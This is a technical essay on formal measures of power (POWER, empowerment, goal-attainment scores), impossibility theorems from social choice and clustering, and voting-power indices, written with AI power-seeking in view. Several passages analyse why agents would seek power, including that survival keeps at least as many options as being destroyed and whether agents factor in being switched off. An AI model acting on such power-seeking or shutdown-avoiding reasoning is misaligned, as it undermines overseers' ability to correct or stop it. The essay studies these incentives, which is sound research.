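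As γ approaches 1, differences in POWER that the agent can make up for by waiting disappear. Turner proves that POWER at γ = 1 is equal everywhere in a process whose states can all reach one another. Suppose the agent can eventually get from s to s′ with certainty. Starting from s, it can travel to s′ and then act as if it had started there, and the journey doesn't affect its long-run average reward. So s has at least as much POWER as s′. If the agent can also get back, the two states have equal POWER.

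Three rooms in a row show how the difference fades. The agent can stay in any room or move to a neighbouring one. The middle room has a POWER of 3/4 at every discount factor, because every room is at most one step away. For an end room, direct calculation with uniform rewards gives

$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{\gamma + \gamma^2}{24}$$

The gap between them is 0.083 at γ = 0, 0.012 at γ = 0.9, 0.001 at γ = 0.99 and 0 at γ = 1. Turner and colleagues prove that the POWER of any two states differs by at most 1 − γ if each state can reach the other with certainty in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

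Long horizons also even out empowerment across states. In the survey's maze, an agent with 100 steps can reach every cell from every other, so all cells have the same empowerment. The survey calls this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings who can do everything from anywhere have no reason to prefer one place to another.

One odd consequence of these ties is that a prisoner who is certain to be released one day has at least as much POWER at γ = 1 as someone already free, however long the sentence. Another is that no action can be expected to increase POWER, so an agent that can stay where it is does as well, in terms of POWER, by staying as by doing anything else. Seeking power therefore amounts to avoiding permanent losses.

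We could restore some of the lost differences by ranking two states according to their order at all discount factors close enough to 1, instead of their values at 1 itself. The middle room would then rank above the end rooms. But any permanent advantage would still outweigh any finite delay. If the lane had ℓ forced steps instead of one, Turner's formula for delays gives it a POWER of

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{\ell}}{2} + \frac{3}{4}\gamma^{\ell}$$

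The lane overtakes the fork at γ = 0.960 if it has ten forced steps, and at about 0.9996 if it has a thousand. However long the lane is, it overtakes the fork at some γ below 1. When γ is close enough to 1, someone who must wait a million years for a third option would count as more powerful than someone who has two options now.

### Asking only that equal delays change nothing

The remaining solution is to require only the weak form of horizon robustness, Heitzig and Potham's delay invariance, under which an equal wait for two people leaves their ranking unchanged. The proof above doesn't apply to this condition, because the options at the fork and the lane arrive at different times.

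The condition still rules out some measures, since empowerment at a fixed number of steps fails it. A constant discount factor γ avoids the problem, because each step of waiting lowers the goal-attainment measure by the same ζ log₂(1/γ) bits in every situation where none of the person's goals has been attained. At γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, that is 0.30 bits.

Heitzig and Potham's axiom concerns lists of capabilities that all shrink by the same factor, but a real wait doesn't quite have that effect. Their example assumes that the waiting state satisfies none of the person's goals. But they also require every state to belong to at least one goal, so a person who waits has always attained at least one goal. If every state is a goal, the ranking survives, but waiting can raise the score. At γ = 0.9, putting a waiting room in front of the fork raises the score from 1.39 to 1.64 bits, because being in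 the waiting room counts as a success.

With broader goals, an equal wait can reverse the ranking. Suppose the goals are to be indoors, to be outdoors and to have tea. Ann and Ben are both outdoors. Ann can be sure of getting indoors in one step but can't get tea. Ben can't get indoors, but he can get tea from an outdoor stall in one step with probability 0.9. At γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, Ann's sum is 1.81 and Ben's is 1.66. Now suppose both start one step earlier, in an indoor waiting room that leads out to where they were. Both are then already indoors, so Ann loses her only advantage. Her sum is still 1.81, and Ben's rises to 2.34.

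The condition also doesn't determine the discount factor, γ. Heitzig and Potham treat it as a parameter to set and note that smaller values put more weight on goals attainable in the short term. An AI system that maximised this measure and could choose where a person starts would choose the fork at γ = 0.5 and the lane at γ = 0.9, and delay invariance is compatible with either choice.

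## Which conditions hold together, and the ways out of a conflict

Five groups of conditions conflict. No measure can meet every condition on any of these lines:

- The securing form of reliability and chance-split invariance.
- The securing form and the noise form, because the noise form implies chance-split invariance.
- Choice-split invariance, relabelling invariance, and the rule that a choice between two sure outcomes beats any single sure outcome.
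- Weak monotonicity, the same rule about two sure outcomes, and one ranking for every horizon, if the measure counts only what the agent can bring about within the horizon.
- Additivity over unrelated games, a score below 1 for every goal not yet attained, and the rest of Heitzig and Potham's conditions on an individual's power.

### What remains without the troublesome conditions

If we give up the securing form, choice-split invariance and the strong form of horizon robustness, then at a fixed horizon we can keep weak monotonicity, the noise form, all three forms of goal independence, relabelling invariance and chance-split invariance. Empowerment meets all the conditions we keep. So does the goal-attainment measure with exponent ζ = 1 if every outcome counts as a goal, since it is then the logarithm of summed reachability. Both measures also give two sure outcomes a higher score than one.

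These two measures can still rank two machines in opposite orders. Each machine has a tea button and a coffee button. The silent machine gives the wrong drink 10% of the time. The visible machine never gives the wrong drink, but it gives nothing 40% of the time.

| Measure | Silent machine | Visible machine |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.531 bits | 0.600 bits |
| Goal-attainment measure, ζ = 1 | 0.848 bits | 0.678 bits |

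On the silent machine, the best chance of each drink is 0.9, so the sum is 1.8. On the visible machine, the best chances are 0.6 for tea, 0.6 for coffee and 0.4 for nothing, which add up to 1.6. The second row shows the logarithms of these sums. A person who wants tea and can press only once is better off with the silent machine, where the chance of getting tea is 0.9 instead of 0.6.

Empowerment is higher for the visible machine because it is measured by channel capacity, which concerns long messages. Over 1,000 presses, a sender could reliably convey about 600 bits through the visible machine and 531 through the silent one. The receiver can ignore presses that leave the tray empty, but cannot tell a wrong drink from a right one.

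Information theorists call the quantity in the second row maximal leakage. Suppose someone presses one of the two buttons at random and an observer has to guess which. Without seeing the result, the observer is right half the time. Seeing it raises the chance of a correct guess to 0.9 on the silent machine and 0.8 on the visible one, where an empty tray gives no clue about which button was pressed. These chances are 1.8 and 1.6 times the original one half, and the factors equal the sums above.

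Many other formulas also meet the conditions. To construct one, take any reference distribution q over outcomes and find the option in the feasible set F that lies farthest from it. Then choose q to make this greatest distance as small as possible:

$$R(F) = \min_q \max_{p \in F} D(p \,\|\, q)$$

R is a kind of radius of the feasible set. It equals empowerment if D is the expected logarithm of the ratio p(o)/q(o), and it equals the goal-attainment measure at ζ = 1 if D is the logarithm of the largest such ratio. Any other D also works if processing two distributions in the same way never moves them farther apart. R then can't grow when we process the outcomes, and it can't shrink when we add options. One such D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any event. With this D, the silent machine scores 0.4 and the visible one 0.3.

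Adding the sum rule, which requires the scores of unrelated choices to add up, excludes total variation. Under total variation, a choice between two sure outcomes scores 1/2, so two unrelated choices of this kind should score 1 together, but the four sure outcomes they produce score only 3/4. The two measures in the table both obey the sum rule and Shannon's rule for combining channels whose outputs never overlap, so neither rule decides between them. Rényi's divergences of order α give a continuous family of measures from empowerment at α = 1 to maximal leakage as α grows without limit, and every member obeys both rules. At α = 2, for instance, the silent machine scores 0.714 bits and the visible one 0.640.

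One rule picks out empowerment within this family. If a machine visibly fails with probability e, whatever the person does, its score should be multiplied by 1 − e. This is Shannon's grouping condition for the case where chance decides whether the choice takes place at all. The plain machine scores 1 bit, so the visible machine, with e = 0.4, should score 0.6 bits, and only empowerment gives that figure. But the rule is hard to defend as part of the meaning of power, because a person who wants tea immediately has no obvious reason to accept it.

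Strict monotonicity also fits with the other conditions, although neither of the two measures meets it. Call two lotteries ε-apart if the total variation distance between them is greater than ε, and let N(ε) be the largest number of lotteries in the feasible set of which every two are ε-apart. Consider the score

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} 2^{-n} \log_2 N(2^{-n})$$

Processing never moves lotteries farther apart, so it can't raise any N(ε). Enlarging the feasible set can't lower any N(ε), and it raises N(ε) once ε is small enough, because the number of lotteries that fit grows with the set's volume. The score therefore meets both the noise form and strict monotonicity. A single sure outcome scores 0, and the plain machine and the lucky-dip machine each score 2. The formula is contrived and serves here only to show that the conditions don't contradict each other.

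Equal delays also cause no conflict if we require only weak monotonicity, because discounted summed reachability keeps two machines in the same order when both become further away by the same amount.

### Voters, prizes and clusters

The most famous impossibility theorem, Kenneth Arrow's, concerns rules that combine the rankings of several voters into one group ranking. Arrow asked for a rule that works whatever the voters' rankings are and meets three other conditions. If everyone prefers x to y, the group should too. How the group ranks x and y should depend only on how each voter ranks those two. No voter should be a dictator whose preferences always prevail. With at least three alternatives, no rule meets all these requirements.

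Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. Suppose one voter ranks tea above coffee above soup, another coffee above soup above tea, and a third soup above tea above coffee. Two out of three then prefer tea to coffee, two prefer coffee to soup, and two prefer soup to tea.

Measuring power closely resembles voting if we treat each possible goal as a voter that ranks situations by how well an agent with that goal could do in them. If the possible goals have these three rankings and are equally common, a vote among them produces the same cycle for three machines that each serve one drink. POWER avoids the cycle by averaging the rewards themselves instead of using only rankings, which requires someone to decide how much one goal's reward counts against another's. The dominance order avoids it by ranking two situations only if all goals agree. The counterpart in Arrow's setting is a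 group that ranks x above y only when nobody objects. This rule has no dictator and never produces a cycle, but it leaves most pairs unranked.

A theorem that Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved in 1984 also depends on ranking every pair. A person ranks some prizes from worst to best and must then rank boxes of prizes. Someone else will draw one prize from the box, and the person doesn't know how. Two conditions seem natural:

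- Dominance: adding a prize better than everything in a box improves the box, and adding one worse than everything in it makes the box worse.
- Independence: if box A is better than box B, then adding the same new prize to both never makes B the better one, though the two may tie.

These conditions apply when the person doesn't choose the prize, so they aren't conditions on power. If the person did choose, an extra bad prize would do no harm. The conflict between the conditions is still instructive. *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (Geist and Endriss, 2011) gives a short proof of it for six prizes, numbered here from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

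1. Every box ties with the box that holds only its best and worst prizes. For example, {3} beats {2, 3}, so adding 1 to both makes {1, 3} at least as good as {1, 2, 3}. Likewise {1, 2} beats {1}, so adding 3 makes {1, 2, 3} at least as good as {1, 3}.
2. Suppose {4} were better than {2, 5}. Adding 1 would make {1, 4} at least as good as {1, 2, 5}. By step 1, {1, 2, 3, 4} would be at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, which contradicts dominance. So {2, 5} is at least as good as {4}.
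3. By dominance {4} beats {3, 4}, which beats {3}. So {2, 5} beats {3}.
4. Adding 6 makes {2, 5, 6} at least as good as {3, 6}. By step 1, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} is at least as good as {3, 4, 5, 6}, which again contradicts dominance.

Small changes to the assumptions remove the conflict. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Maly, 2022) describes a partial ranking that meets both conditions for any number of prizes. It ranks one box at least as high as another if its best prize is at least as good as the other's best and its worst is at least as good as the other's worst, so it doesn't rank {1, 3} against {2}. A complete ranking can meet both conditions with five prizes, or with six if the box {1, 2} is left out.

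Leaving some pairs of boxes unranked doesn't always resolve a conflict. Strict independence requires that adding the same prize to two boxes preserve a strict preference between them, not just avoid reversing it. With three prizes, {1, 2} beats {1}, so adding 3 to both makes {1, 2, 3} beat {1, 3}. But {3} beats {2, 3}, so adding 1 to both makes {1, 3} beat {1, 2, 3}. The conditions require both of these contradictory rankings, so leaving other pairs unranked doesn't remove the conflict.

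It can also be hard to tell whether a smaller collection of boxes is safe. Maly shows that deciding whether a given collection allows a complete ranking under both conditions, however the person ranks the prizes, is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Computer scientists believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. If a partial ranking is enough, the problem is coNP-complete, which is probably easier but still hard.

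Changing what a theorem is about can also remove the conflict. Jon Kleinberg proved in 2002 that no rule for sorting points into clusters, given the distances between them, meets all three of the following conditions. Multiplying all distances by the same positive number should not change the clusters. Every possible clustering should result from some set of distances. Moving points in the same cluster closer together, or points in different clusters farther apart, should not change the clusters.

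To see the conflict, take one set of distances for which the rule puts every point in its own cluster, and a second set for which it puts all the points together. If we multiply the second set by a number large enough that each distance exceeds its counterpart in the first, the rule should still put all the points together, because only the scale has changed. But we could also get these larger distances from the first set by moving apart points in separate clusters, so the rule should still keep every point separate.

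Shai Ben-David and Margareta Ackerman replied in 2008 that the conflict comes from requiring the rule to pick one clustering. They instead considered a score for how well a clustering fits the distances. Their version of the third condition requires that a clustering's score never fall when its clusters become tighter and farther apart. The restated conditions hold together because this can be true of two clusterings at once, whereas a rule can output only one.

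Designers of penalties on side effects, such as those based on reachability or attainable utility, may face a conflict too. Ideally, a penalty would use no human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do useful work. Any two of these are easy to get. For example, suppose an agent can never gain more than 1 from its goal, and we subtract 2 from its score if it does anything at all. This penalty uses no human values, and it prevents every catastrophe the agent could cause because the agent will do nothing, but that also means the agent does no useful work.

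People disagree about whether all three conditions can hold together, and the question will stay open until someone defines "catastrophe" and "useful" precisely enough for a proof. One reason for doubt is that what counts as a catastrophe depends on what people care about. If people had cared above all about never losing to a machine at Go, a Go program would have been a catastrophe, although it changes little in the physical world. One could let the agent take into account that people may switch it off if they disapprove, but the measure would then depend on their values through their approval.

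### Searching for conflicts by computer

Geist and Endriss found a way to search automatically for theorems like Kannai and Peleg's. They fix a small number of prizes and turn the conditions into a long logical formula. For each pair of boxes, one variable records whether the first is at least as good as the second, and a few more variables record the ranking of the prizes. Six prizes make 63 boxes, so there are 63² + 6² = 4,005 variables. A standard program called a SAT solver then searches for values that make the formula true. For Kannai and Peleg's conditions, it showed in about five seconds that none exist. There are about 1.5 × 10⁹⁷ possible rankings of the 63 boxes, far too many to check one by one.

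This proves the result only for six prizes. Geist and Endriss therefore proved that if any conditions of a certain logical form conflict for one number of prizes, they also conflict for every larger number. Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin had earlier reduced Arrow's theorem to the case of two voters and three alternatives in a similar way.

The search covered 20 conditions from the literature and up to eight prizes, or almost 8.5 million combinations of conditions and sizes. It took about a day because the program skipped many cases, since any set of conditions that contains a conflicting set also conflicts. The search found 84 minimal conflicts, each of which would disappear if any one condition were removed or fewer prizes were used. One involved four conditions that economists had published as consistent in 2000. Ritxar Arlegi had pointed out the mistake in 2003 but had not proved that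 the conditions conflict. The method can miss conflicts that first arise with nine or more prizes.

The same method would suit measures of power. If the only probabilities are 0, 1/2 and 1, four drinks allow ten lotteries and therefore 1,023 sets of lotteries. Comparing every pair of sets takes about a million variables, 16 times as many as eight prizes need. A conflict among these tables would rule out a measure on all tables, because such a measure would have to work on these too. If the solver found no conflict, there might still be one among tables with finer probabilities.

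### Giving up a complete ranking

A ranking that leaves some pairs of states unranked resolves the conflict over time horizons. Suppose we take, for each state, the set of distributions over states that the agent can bring about after exactly n steps, and rank one state above another only if its set contains the other's. At one step, the agent can reach a or b from the fork but only c from the lane, so neither ranks above the other. At two steps, it can reach everything from the lane that it can from the fork, and d as well, so the lane ranks above the fork.

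As the horizon grows, a strict ranking in this order may become a tie, but it can't reverse. If the agent starting from x can match every distribution available from y after n steps, it can then continue as it would have from y, so it can also match every distribution available from y at later steps. The conflict returns if we add relabelling invariance, because renaming c as a puts the lane below the fork at one step.

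The other conflicts remain. Under the securing form, the machine ranks higher if we ignore the random milk, but under chance-split invariance it ranks the same. As with strict independence, both comparisons follow from the conditions themselves. The dominance order avoids a contradiction by meeting neither condition. For example, it leaves the plain machine and the lucky dip unranked.

Oberman builds on this order in his work on an AI adviser. He sets four conditions for a measure of power:

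- It uses no distribution over reward functions.
- It measures the ability to make outcomes different, and not how valuable the outcomes happen to be.
- The adviser's power is zero if its messages have no effect, and equals that of an agent acting directly if the person always complies.
- Subtracting one value from another gives a single number for how much power the person has lost.

Oberman rejects POWER because it fails the first two conditions. A state "showered with reward regardless of action" has high POWER, although the agent there controls nothing. This criticism depends on the distribution of rewards, because such a state has the lowest possible POWER when all rewards are independent draws from one distribution. Empowerment passes the first two conditions, but he rejects it because we can't tell from a loss measured in bits what the person can still get by their own standards. The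 dominance order meets every condition it can express but can't give a single number.

Oberman's own solution uses two measures. The adviser's power is the largest change, measured in total variation, that it can make to the distribution of what happens. The person's power is the value they can guarantee under each utility function, but the working index of their loss uses only their initial utility function.

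Oberman holds that both measures meet the second condition, but the working index seems open to his own objection to POWER. In one of his examples, the world is in either a good or a bad state, and the person's only action, "carry on", does not change it. Without the adviser's influence, the value they can guarantee is the highest possible in the good state and 0 in the bad one, although they control nothing. The number measures how well off the person is, which the fourth condition arguably calls for and the second excludes.

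Oberman's definition of the feasible set also has a problem. He uses each policy's discounted visits to state-action pairs, including the one at the start. Suppose γ = 0.9 and y is any state. Consider a utility function that gives 10 for being in y and, at every step, subtracts 9 times the probability that the next state is y. After discounting, the amount subtracted for arriving in y later exactly cancels the 10 for being there, so whatever the agent does, its total is 10 if it starts in y and 0 if it starts anywhere else. Every state therefore has a higher total than all the others under some utility function, so the order as written never ranks two different states. This doesn't affect Oberman's theorems about influence, which compare the same state at different levels of influence.

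Leaving out the first time step solves the problem, much as Turner and colleagues subtract the starting reward from POWER. But the new order leaves many pairs of states unranked. The same argument, applied one step later, shows that the remaining visits determine the distribution of the next state. So x ranks at least as high as y exactly when x offers every distribution over next states that y offers. The ranking no longer depends on the discount factor γ, and the fork and the lane are unranked at every γ.

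*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* avoids the problem by comparing only final outcomes. It examines which rankings by power would predict the choices of an agent whose goals we don't know. It draws the agent's utility function at random, assuming that swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't change how likely a function is, that no range of utility functions has zero probability, and that the agent almost certainly doesn't value all outcomes equally.

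When one set of lotteries simply contains another, the agent is only more likely than not to choose the larger set. The paper also considers a stronger relation, in which the smaller set lies inside the larger one without touching its boundary. The agent is then almost certain to choose the larger set, because it can improve on any lottery in the smaller set by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

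These relations cover some cases that matter to arguments about AI. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left. If it could have brought about the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival offers at least as much power. This argument doesn't cover Thorstad's Dreamland, where the agent still has choices after someone switches it off. Free information never reduces power, because the agent can ignore it.

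Letting outcomes be renamed makes more pairs of options comparable but weakens the prediction about which option agents will choose. Suppose one option is a lottery over three outcomes with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and the other is a choice between two lotteries with probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the names of the first two outcomes turns the single lottery into the first of the other two, so a measure that meets both strict monotonicity and relabelling invariance must rank the choice higher. But an agent picks the single lottery whenever it prefers the first outcome to the second, which happens half the time, so agents are no more likely to want the choice.

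The paper proves that no complete ranking predicts choices under these assumptions. The proof holds for three or more outcomes, and two machines with three drinks illustrate it. On the strike-out machine, each button excludes one drink and gives each of the others with probability 1/2. On the boost machine, each button gives one drink with probability 3/5 and each of the others with probability 1/5.

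Someone who likes two of the drinks equally and can't drink the third always gets a good drink from the strike-out machine, but only four times in five from the boost machine. Someone who likes only one drink gets it half the time from the strike-out machine and three times in five from the boost machine. The three assumptions allow nearly all agents to be of either type, so they don't settle which machine most agents would choose.

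The measures of power also differ on these machines. The last row comes from a measure the paper considers, which averages the agent's best chance of bringing about each possible event.

| Measure | Strike-out machine | Boost machine |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.585 bits | 0.214 bits |
| Goal-attainment measure, ζ = 1 | 0.585 bits | 0.848 bits |
| POWER, uniform rewards | 0.625 | 0.600 |
| Average best chance of an event | 0.688 | 0.650 |

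Choosing a particular distribution of utilities lets us rank this pair. If utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, two thirds of agents choose the strike-out machine. Without a distribution, a measure that predicts choices must leave the pair unranked. A measure that meets the conditions, such as empowerment, can still give every situation a number, but a higher number will not always mean that more agents would choose that situation.

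The partial order is most informative about extreme cases. If an agent can bring about any outcome with certainty, its feasible set contains every lottery, so its situation ranks at least as high as any other. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, because a small change in a feasible set changes its value only slightly. The paper concludes that the order predicts more about AI systems with a good chance of gaining such power than about systems in a world where even the strongest face many rivals, since most options there would open some possibilities and close others.

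## Whether the conflicts show that there are several concepts of power

No formula meets both the securing form of reliability and chance-split invariance. This may be because "power" names several concepts, as "bank" names both a business and the side of a river, and the two conditions concern different ones. Each concept could then have its own correct measure, and nobody would have to give up either condition.

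### The argument from conflict

The argument for several concepts has three premises:

- Two conditions contradict each other.
- Each condition is compelling in its own cases.
- Each belongs to a stable use of the word, which people keep even after they have seen the cases that favour the other condition.

The two-table proof establishes the contradiction, and convincing cases support both conditions. A patient who must choose between two operations, each with a 50% chance of killing them, seems to have less power than a patient whose two operations always succeed, which fits the securing form. Printing a random number on every teacup seems to take no power away from the drinker, as chance-split invariance requires.

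The premise about stable use is harder to establish, because people also contradict themselves about a single concept. The step rule and the sum rule for menus both sound natural, but they conflict. That conflict is only about the scale, because the formulas they lead to, k − 1 and the logarithm of k, rank all menus in the same order. The argument needs a conflict about rankings and evidence that people use the word "power" in two ways.

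Linguists test whether a word has more than one meaning by affirming and denying it in the same sentence. "The suitcase is light but not light" makes sense if the speaker means first its weight and then its colour. "The patient has power but doesn't have power" is puzzling until the speaker adds what the power is over, for example that she has power over which operation takes place but not over whether she survives. Even then, "power" seems to mean the same in both halves. This suggests one concept that applies to different questions at least as much as it suggests two concepts.

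### Three candidates on the worked machines

Three concepts are the most plausible candidates. Power might be the number of distinguishable differences an agent can make, which empowerment measures. It might be which outcomes the agent can secure, as in the goal-attainment measure with an exponent ζ of 2. Or it might be how well placed the agent is for a goal that nobody knows yet, which POWER measures with uniform rewards.

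Each candidate matches a familiar way of speaking. Someone who can make a difference "has a say", and someone who can secure an outcome has it "in their power". The remaining candidate is common in discussions of AI. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, follows other writers in using "power" to mean roughly anything, such as money, that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives.

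The next table applies the three measures to machines from the earlier sections. Every outcome counts as a goal, including an empty tray, and there is no discounting.

| Machine | Empowerment | Goal-attainment measure, ζ = 2 | POWER, uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.667 |
| Lucky dip | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.617 |
| Silent | 0.531 bits | 0.696 bits | 0.633 |
| Visible | 0.600 bits | −0.184 bits | 0.600 |
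| Strike-out | 0.585 bits | −0.415 bits | 0.625 |
| Boost | 0.214 bits | 0.111 bits | 0.600 |

Any two of the measures disagree about some pair of machines. Only empowerment favours the visible machine over the silent one, because an empty tray never misleads an observer. Only the goal-attainment measure favours the boost machine over the strike-out machine, because the boost machine gives a better chance of getting any given drink.

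Separating the candidates removes the securing form's conflicts with chance-split invariance and with the noise form. Empowerment keeps the noise form and chance-split invariance, while the other two measures keep the securing form. The other three conflicts remain. All three measures count a red car as a new option beside a blue one, and all three reverse their ranking of the fork and the lane when the horizon changes. Discounting and additivity conflict within the goal-attainment measure. The idea of several concepts therefore explains two of the five conflicts.

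Stopping at three concepts is also hard. Empowerment and summed reachability both measure how well an observer can tell what the agent did, but they rank the silent and visible machines in opposite orders, and a continuous family of measures lies between them. If every reversed ranking marked a new concept, there would be infinitely many concepts of power. The premise about stable use prevents this, because nobody uses the word "power" in a way that corresponds to a Rényi divergence of order 2 rather than order 3.

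### Influence over a decision and a share of a prize

The best precedent for dividing power into two concepts comes from the study of voting. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, separate I-power, a voter's influence over whether a bill passes, from P-power, a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide. They match the absolute Banzhaf measure to I-power and the Shapley–Shubik index to P-power. They credit the Banzhaf measure to Lionel Penrose, who proposed it in 1946.

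Penrose started from how often a voter ends up on the winning side. In the council of the European Community under its 1958 rules, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two, and Luxembourg one, and a bill needed 12 of the 17. If all six voted by coin toss, the 64 possible divisions would be equally likely. France would be on the winning side in 42 of them, Belgium in 38 and Luxembourg in 32. But Luxembourg's vote could never matter, because the other countries all had even numbers of votes and the quota was even too. It would be on the winning side half the time by luck. Penrose removed the luck by doubling the fraction of divisions in which a voter is on the winning side and subtracting 1, which gives France 5/16, Belgium 3/16 and Luxembourg 0. These are also the probabilities that each country's vote decides the result.

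The two notions differ in ways that don't depend on any axiom. I-power fits voters who care about policy, while P-power fits those who want a share of the spoils. I-power still applies under a secret ballot, but P-power doesn't, because the partners in a deal can't check that everyone voted as promised. The sociologist James Coleman objected in 1971 that most votes commit a group to an action and leave no prize to divide. He allowed exceptions, such as a party convention whose winning candidate has favours to hand out.

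This division between P-power and I-power explains why the axioms of the two measures clash. The shares of a fixed prize must add up to the whole, so P-power satisfies the efficiency axiom, and one voter can gain only if another loses. I-power has no such total, which is why all three voters can gain when a committee moves from unanimity to majority rule. Adding up voters' I-power can therefore give the wrong figure for a bloc. The figures for France, Germany and Belgium add up to 13/16, but a bloc of the three that always voted together would have only 3/4. According to *Voting power measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2005), researchers confused the two notions and so treated influence as if it were a sum of money.

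The case meets all three premises, and the secret ballot gives independent evidence of two uses of "power". No comparable evidence separates the securing form from chance-split invariance.

One of several objections to this precedent comes from Felsenthal and Machover themselves, who doubt that P-power is a coherent notion. Shapley's axioms conflict with another condition that they find equally compelling, and no realistic general theory of bargaining supplies the expected shares. They suggest that researchers may have to reject the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of any kind of voting power. If they are right, the precedent contains only one coherent concept of power.

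Turnovec, Mercik and Mazurkiewicz, in *Power Indices*, object to how the notions are matched with the formulas. Both indices can be derived as values of cooperative games, and both can be read as probabilities of being in a decisive position, without any game theory. This agrees with the earlier finding that both figures come from a single voter's choice table, under different assumptions about how the others vote. So two formulas can differ without expressing different concepts, even if the concepts are distinct.

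The premise that each condition is compelling also needs checking. Laruelle and Valenciano, in *A critical reappraisal of some voting power paradoxes*, compare several supposedly natural conditions on voting power with general measures of success and of decisiveness, and the comparison casts doubt on the conditions. People who agree to study influence can still disagree about which formula to use. Abizadeh and Vetta (2024), in *A recursive measure of voting power that satisfies reasonable postulates*, depart from the classical measures of decisiveness and give axioms for a rival measure.

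### Power, luck and ability

Penrose's correction anticipated a distinction that the political theorist Brian Barry drew in 1980. According to *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005), Barry's "luck" is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and "decisiveness" is how much trying raises that probability. Someone has more power the more opposition they can overcome. If Mexico's interests match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier but not more powerful.

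A state can have high POWER even if the person in it is merely lucky. Suppose every reward function in the modeller's distribution gives 0.9 to living in a certain palace, and nobody who lives there can change anything. The palace then has a POWER of 0.9, compared with 2/3 for the plain machine with uniform rewards. This is Oberman's objection to POWER, put in Barry's terms.

With independent uniform rewards, the problem disappears. An agent that ignores its rewards collects 1/2 on average in every situation, just as a voter without influence wins half the time. Penrose's correction, applied to POWER, gives 0 to an agent with only one possible future and 1/3 to the plain machine. The ranking stays the same, because the correction subtracts the same amount for luck in every situation. With other distributions, the average reward from luck varies between situations, so we have to subtract it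 separately for each one. The palace then scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 and the plain machine 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, which reverses their order.

But subtracting luck requires a view of what happens when the agent doesn't try. Suppose everyone wants tea, worth 1, and coffee is worth 0. The plain machine has a POWER of 1. After we subtract luck, the score is 1/2 if an agent that doesn't try picks tea or coffee at random, 0 if the machine serves tea by default, and 1 if it serves coffee by default. The choice table doesn't contain this baseline. Subtracting luck also doesn't give us a second concept of power, because it only separates power from success, which already has its own name.

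The political scientist Keith Dowding took Barry's idea further. In an interview with Boag, he traces it partly to voting indices, since a group can keep winning votes without any member being powerful. He treats power as a disposition that stays the same when other people's preferences change. He distinguishes "outcome power", the ability to bring about results, from "social power", the ability to deliberately change other people's incentives. A hermit with a well-stocked workshop may have plenty of outcome power but no social power.

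Philosophers have also long separated having a power from using it. Bales notes that on one influential view, a person can be dominated by someone who never interferes with them, because the ability to interfere is enough. Bales also cites Peter Morriss for the idea of power as a capacity to act. Morriss distinguished ability, which concerns what people could do in suitable conditions, from "ableness", which concerns what they can do in their actual conditions. A poor person has the ability to eat caviar but not the ableness, because they can't afford it.

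The formulas all start from actual conditions, but they treat skill differently. Empowerment and POWER are calculated as if the agent makes the best use of its options, whereas Heitzig and Potham's measure depends on how well the person would do, mistakes included. This explains the dispute over long menus. Weak monotonicity holds for what someone could do with perfect choices but fails for what people would manage in practice. The winning lottery ticket is a similar case. Here people do seem to keep both uses of the word "power", so the argument for two concepts is stronger than it is for the securing form.

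### Theories that use two notions

Some researchers use two definitions from the start. Oberman measures a person's power by what they can still secure and an AI adviser's by how much it can change the world, so the adviser's capacity to do damage counts in full. He argues that a single definition would either credit the adviser with results that come from the person's own resourcefulness or miss a message that closes off options but changes nothing else.

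A single press of the plain machine shows the difference. The person would normally choose tea but follows the adviser 30% of the time. The adviser can shift the probability of coffee from 0 to 0.3, so its power is 0.3. A person who wants tea can be sure of only a 70% chance of getting it. A person who likes both drinks equally loses nothing they care about, but the adviser's power over the drink is still 0.3.

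Where the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, more influence never weakens the adviser. Oberman proves that it also never raises the value the person can guarantee, for any utility function, if the person ignores the advice whenever they don't follow it. The two notions of power therefore move in opposite directions. But both are defined from the set of futures an agent can bring about, so the theory supports one idea applied to two questions more than it supports two unrelated concepts.

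For rules that give nobody a reason to misreport their preferences, Basteck and Lojkine define both freedom and power over others from a person's menu. The menu is the set of outcomes the person could cause by reporting different preferences while everyone else's reports stay fixed. It is their freedom when we look only at what matters to them, and their power over others when we look at what matters to others.

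Suppose three people each choose one object from a, b and c, in a fixed order, and the last two both prefer a to b and b to c. If the first takes a, the second gets b and the third gets c. If the first takes b, they get a and c, and if the first takes c, they get a and b. The first person can choose among three objects and among three results for the other two, but can give the second person only a or b.

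The two threes are equal because of a general result. Basteck and Lojkine prove that a person's freedom and power over all the others have the same size if that person can't change anyone else's result without changing their own, and can't change their own without changing someone else's. They also prove that one rule is at least as good as another for everyone, and better for someone, exactly when it gives everyone at least as large a menu and someone a larger one. This second result requires that each outcome that matters to a person could be their unique favourite. Freedom and welfare are different things, but under this condition these two ways of comparing whole rules agree.

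Another result, an impossibility theorem, connects the two notions. It applies to rules that assign one object to each person, are efficient, and cannot be profitably manipulated by any group. Under top trading cycles, everyone starts with one object and points to the owner of their favourite, people in a closed loop trade and leave, and the rest repeat the process. Each person can then choose from all the objects under some preferences of the others, but one person can sometimes determine exactly which object another gets. If people instead choose in a fixed order, nobody can move another person between more than two objects, but the order determines in advance who has the most freedom. With at least four people, no rule of this kind both gives everyone full freedom under some preferences of the others and prevents anyone from moving another person between more than two objects.

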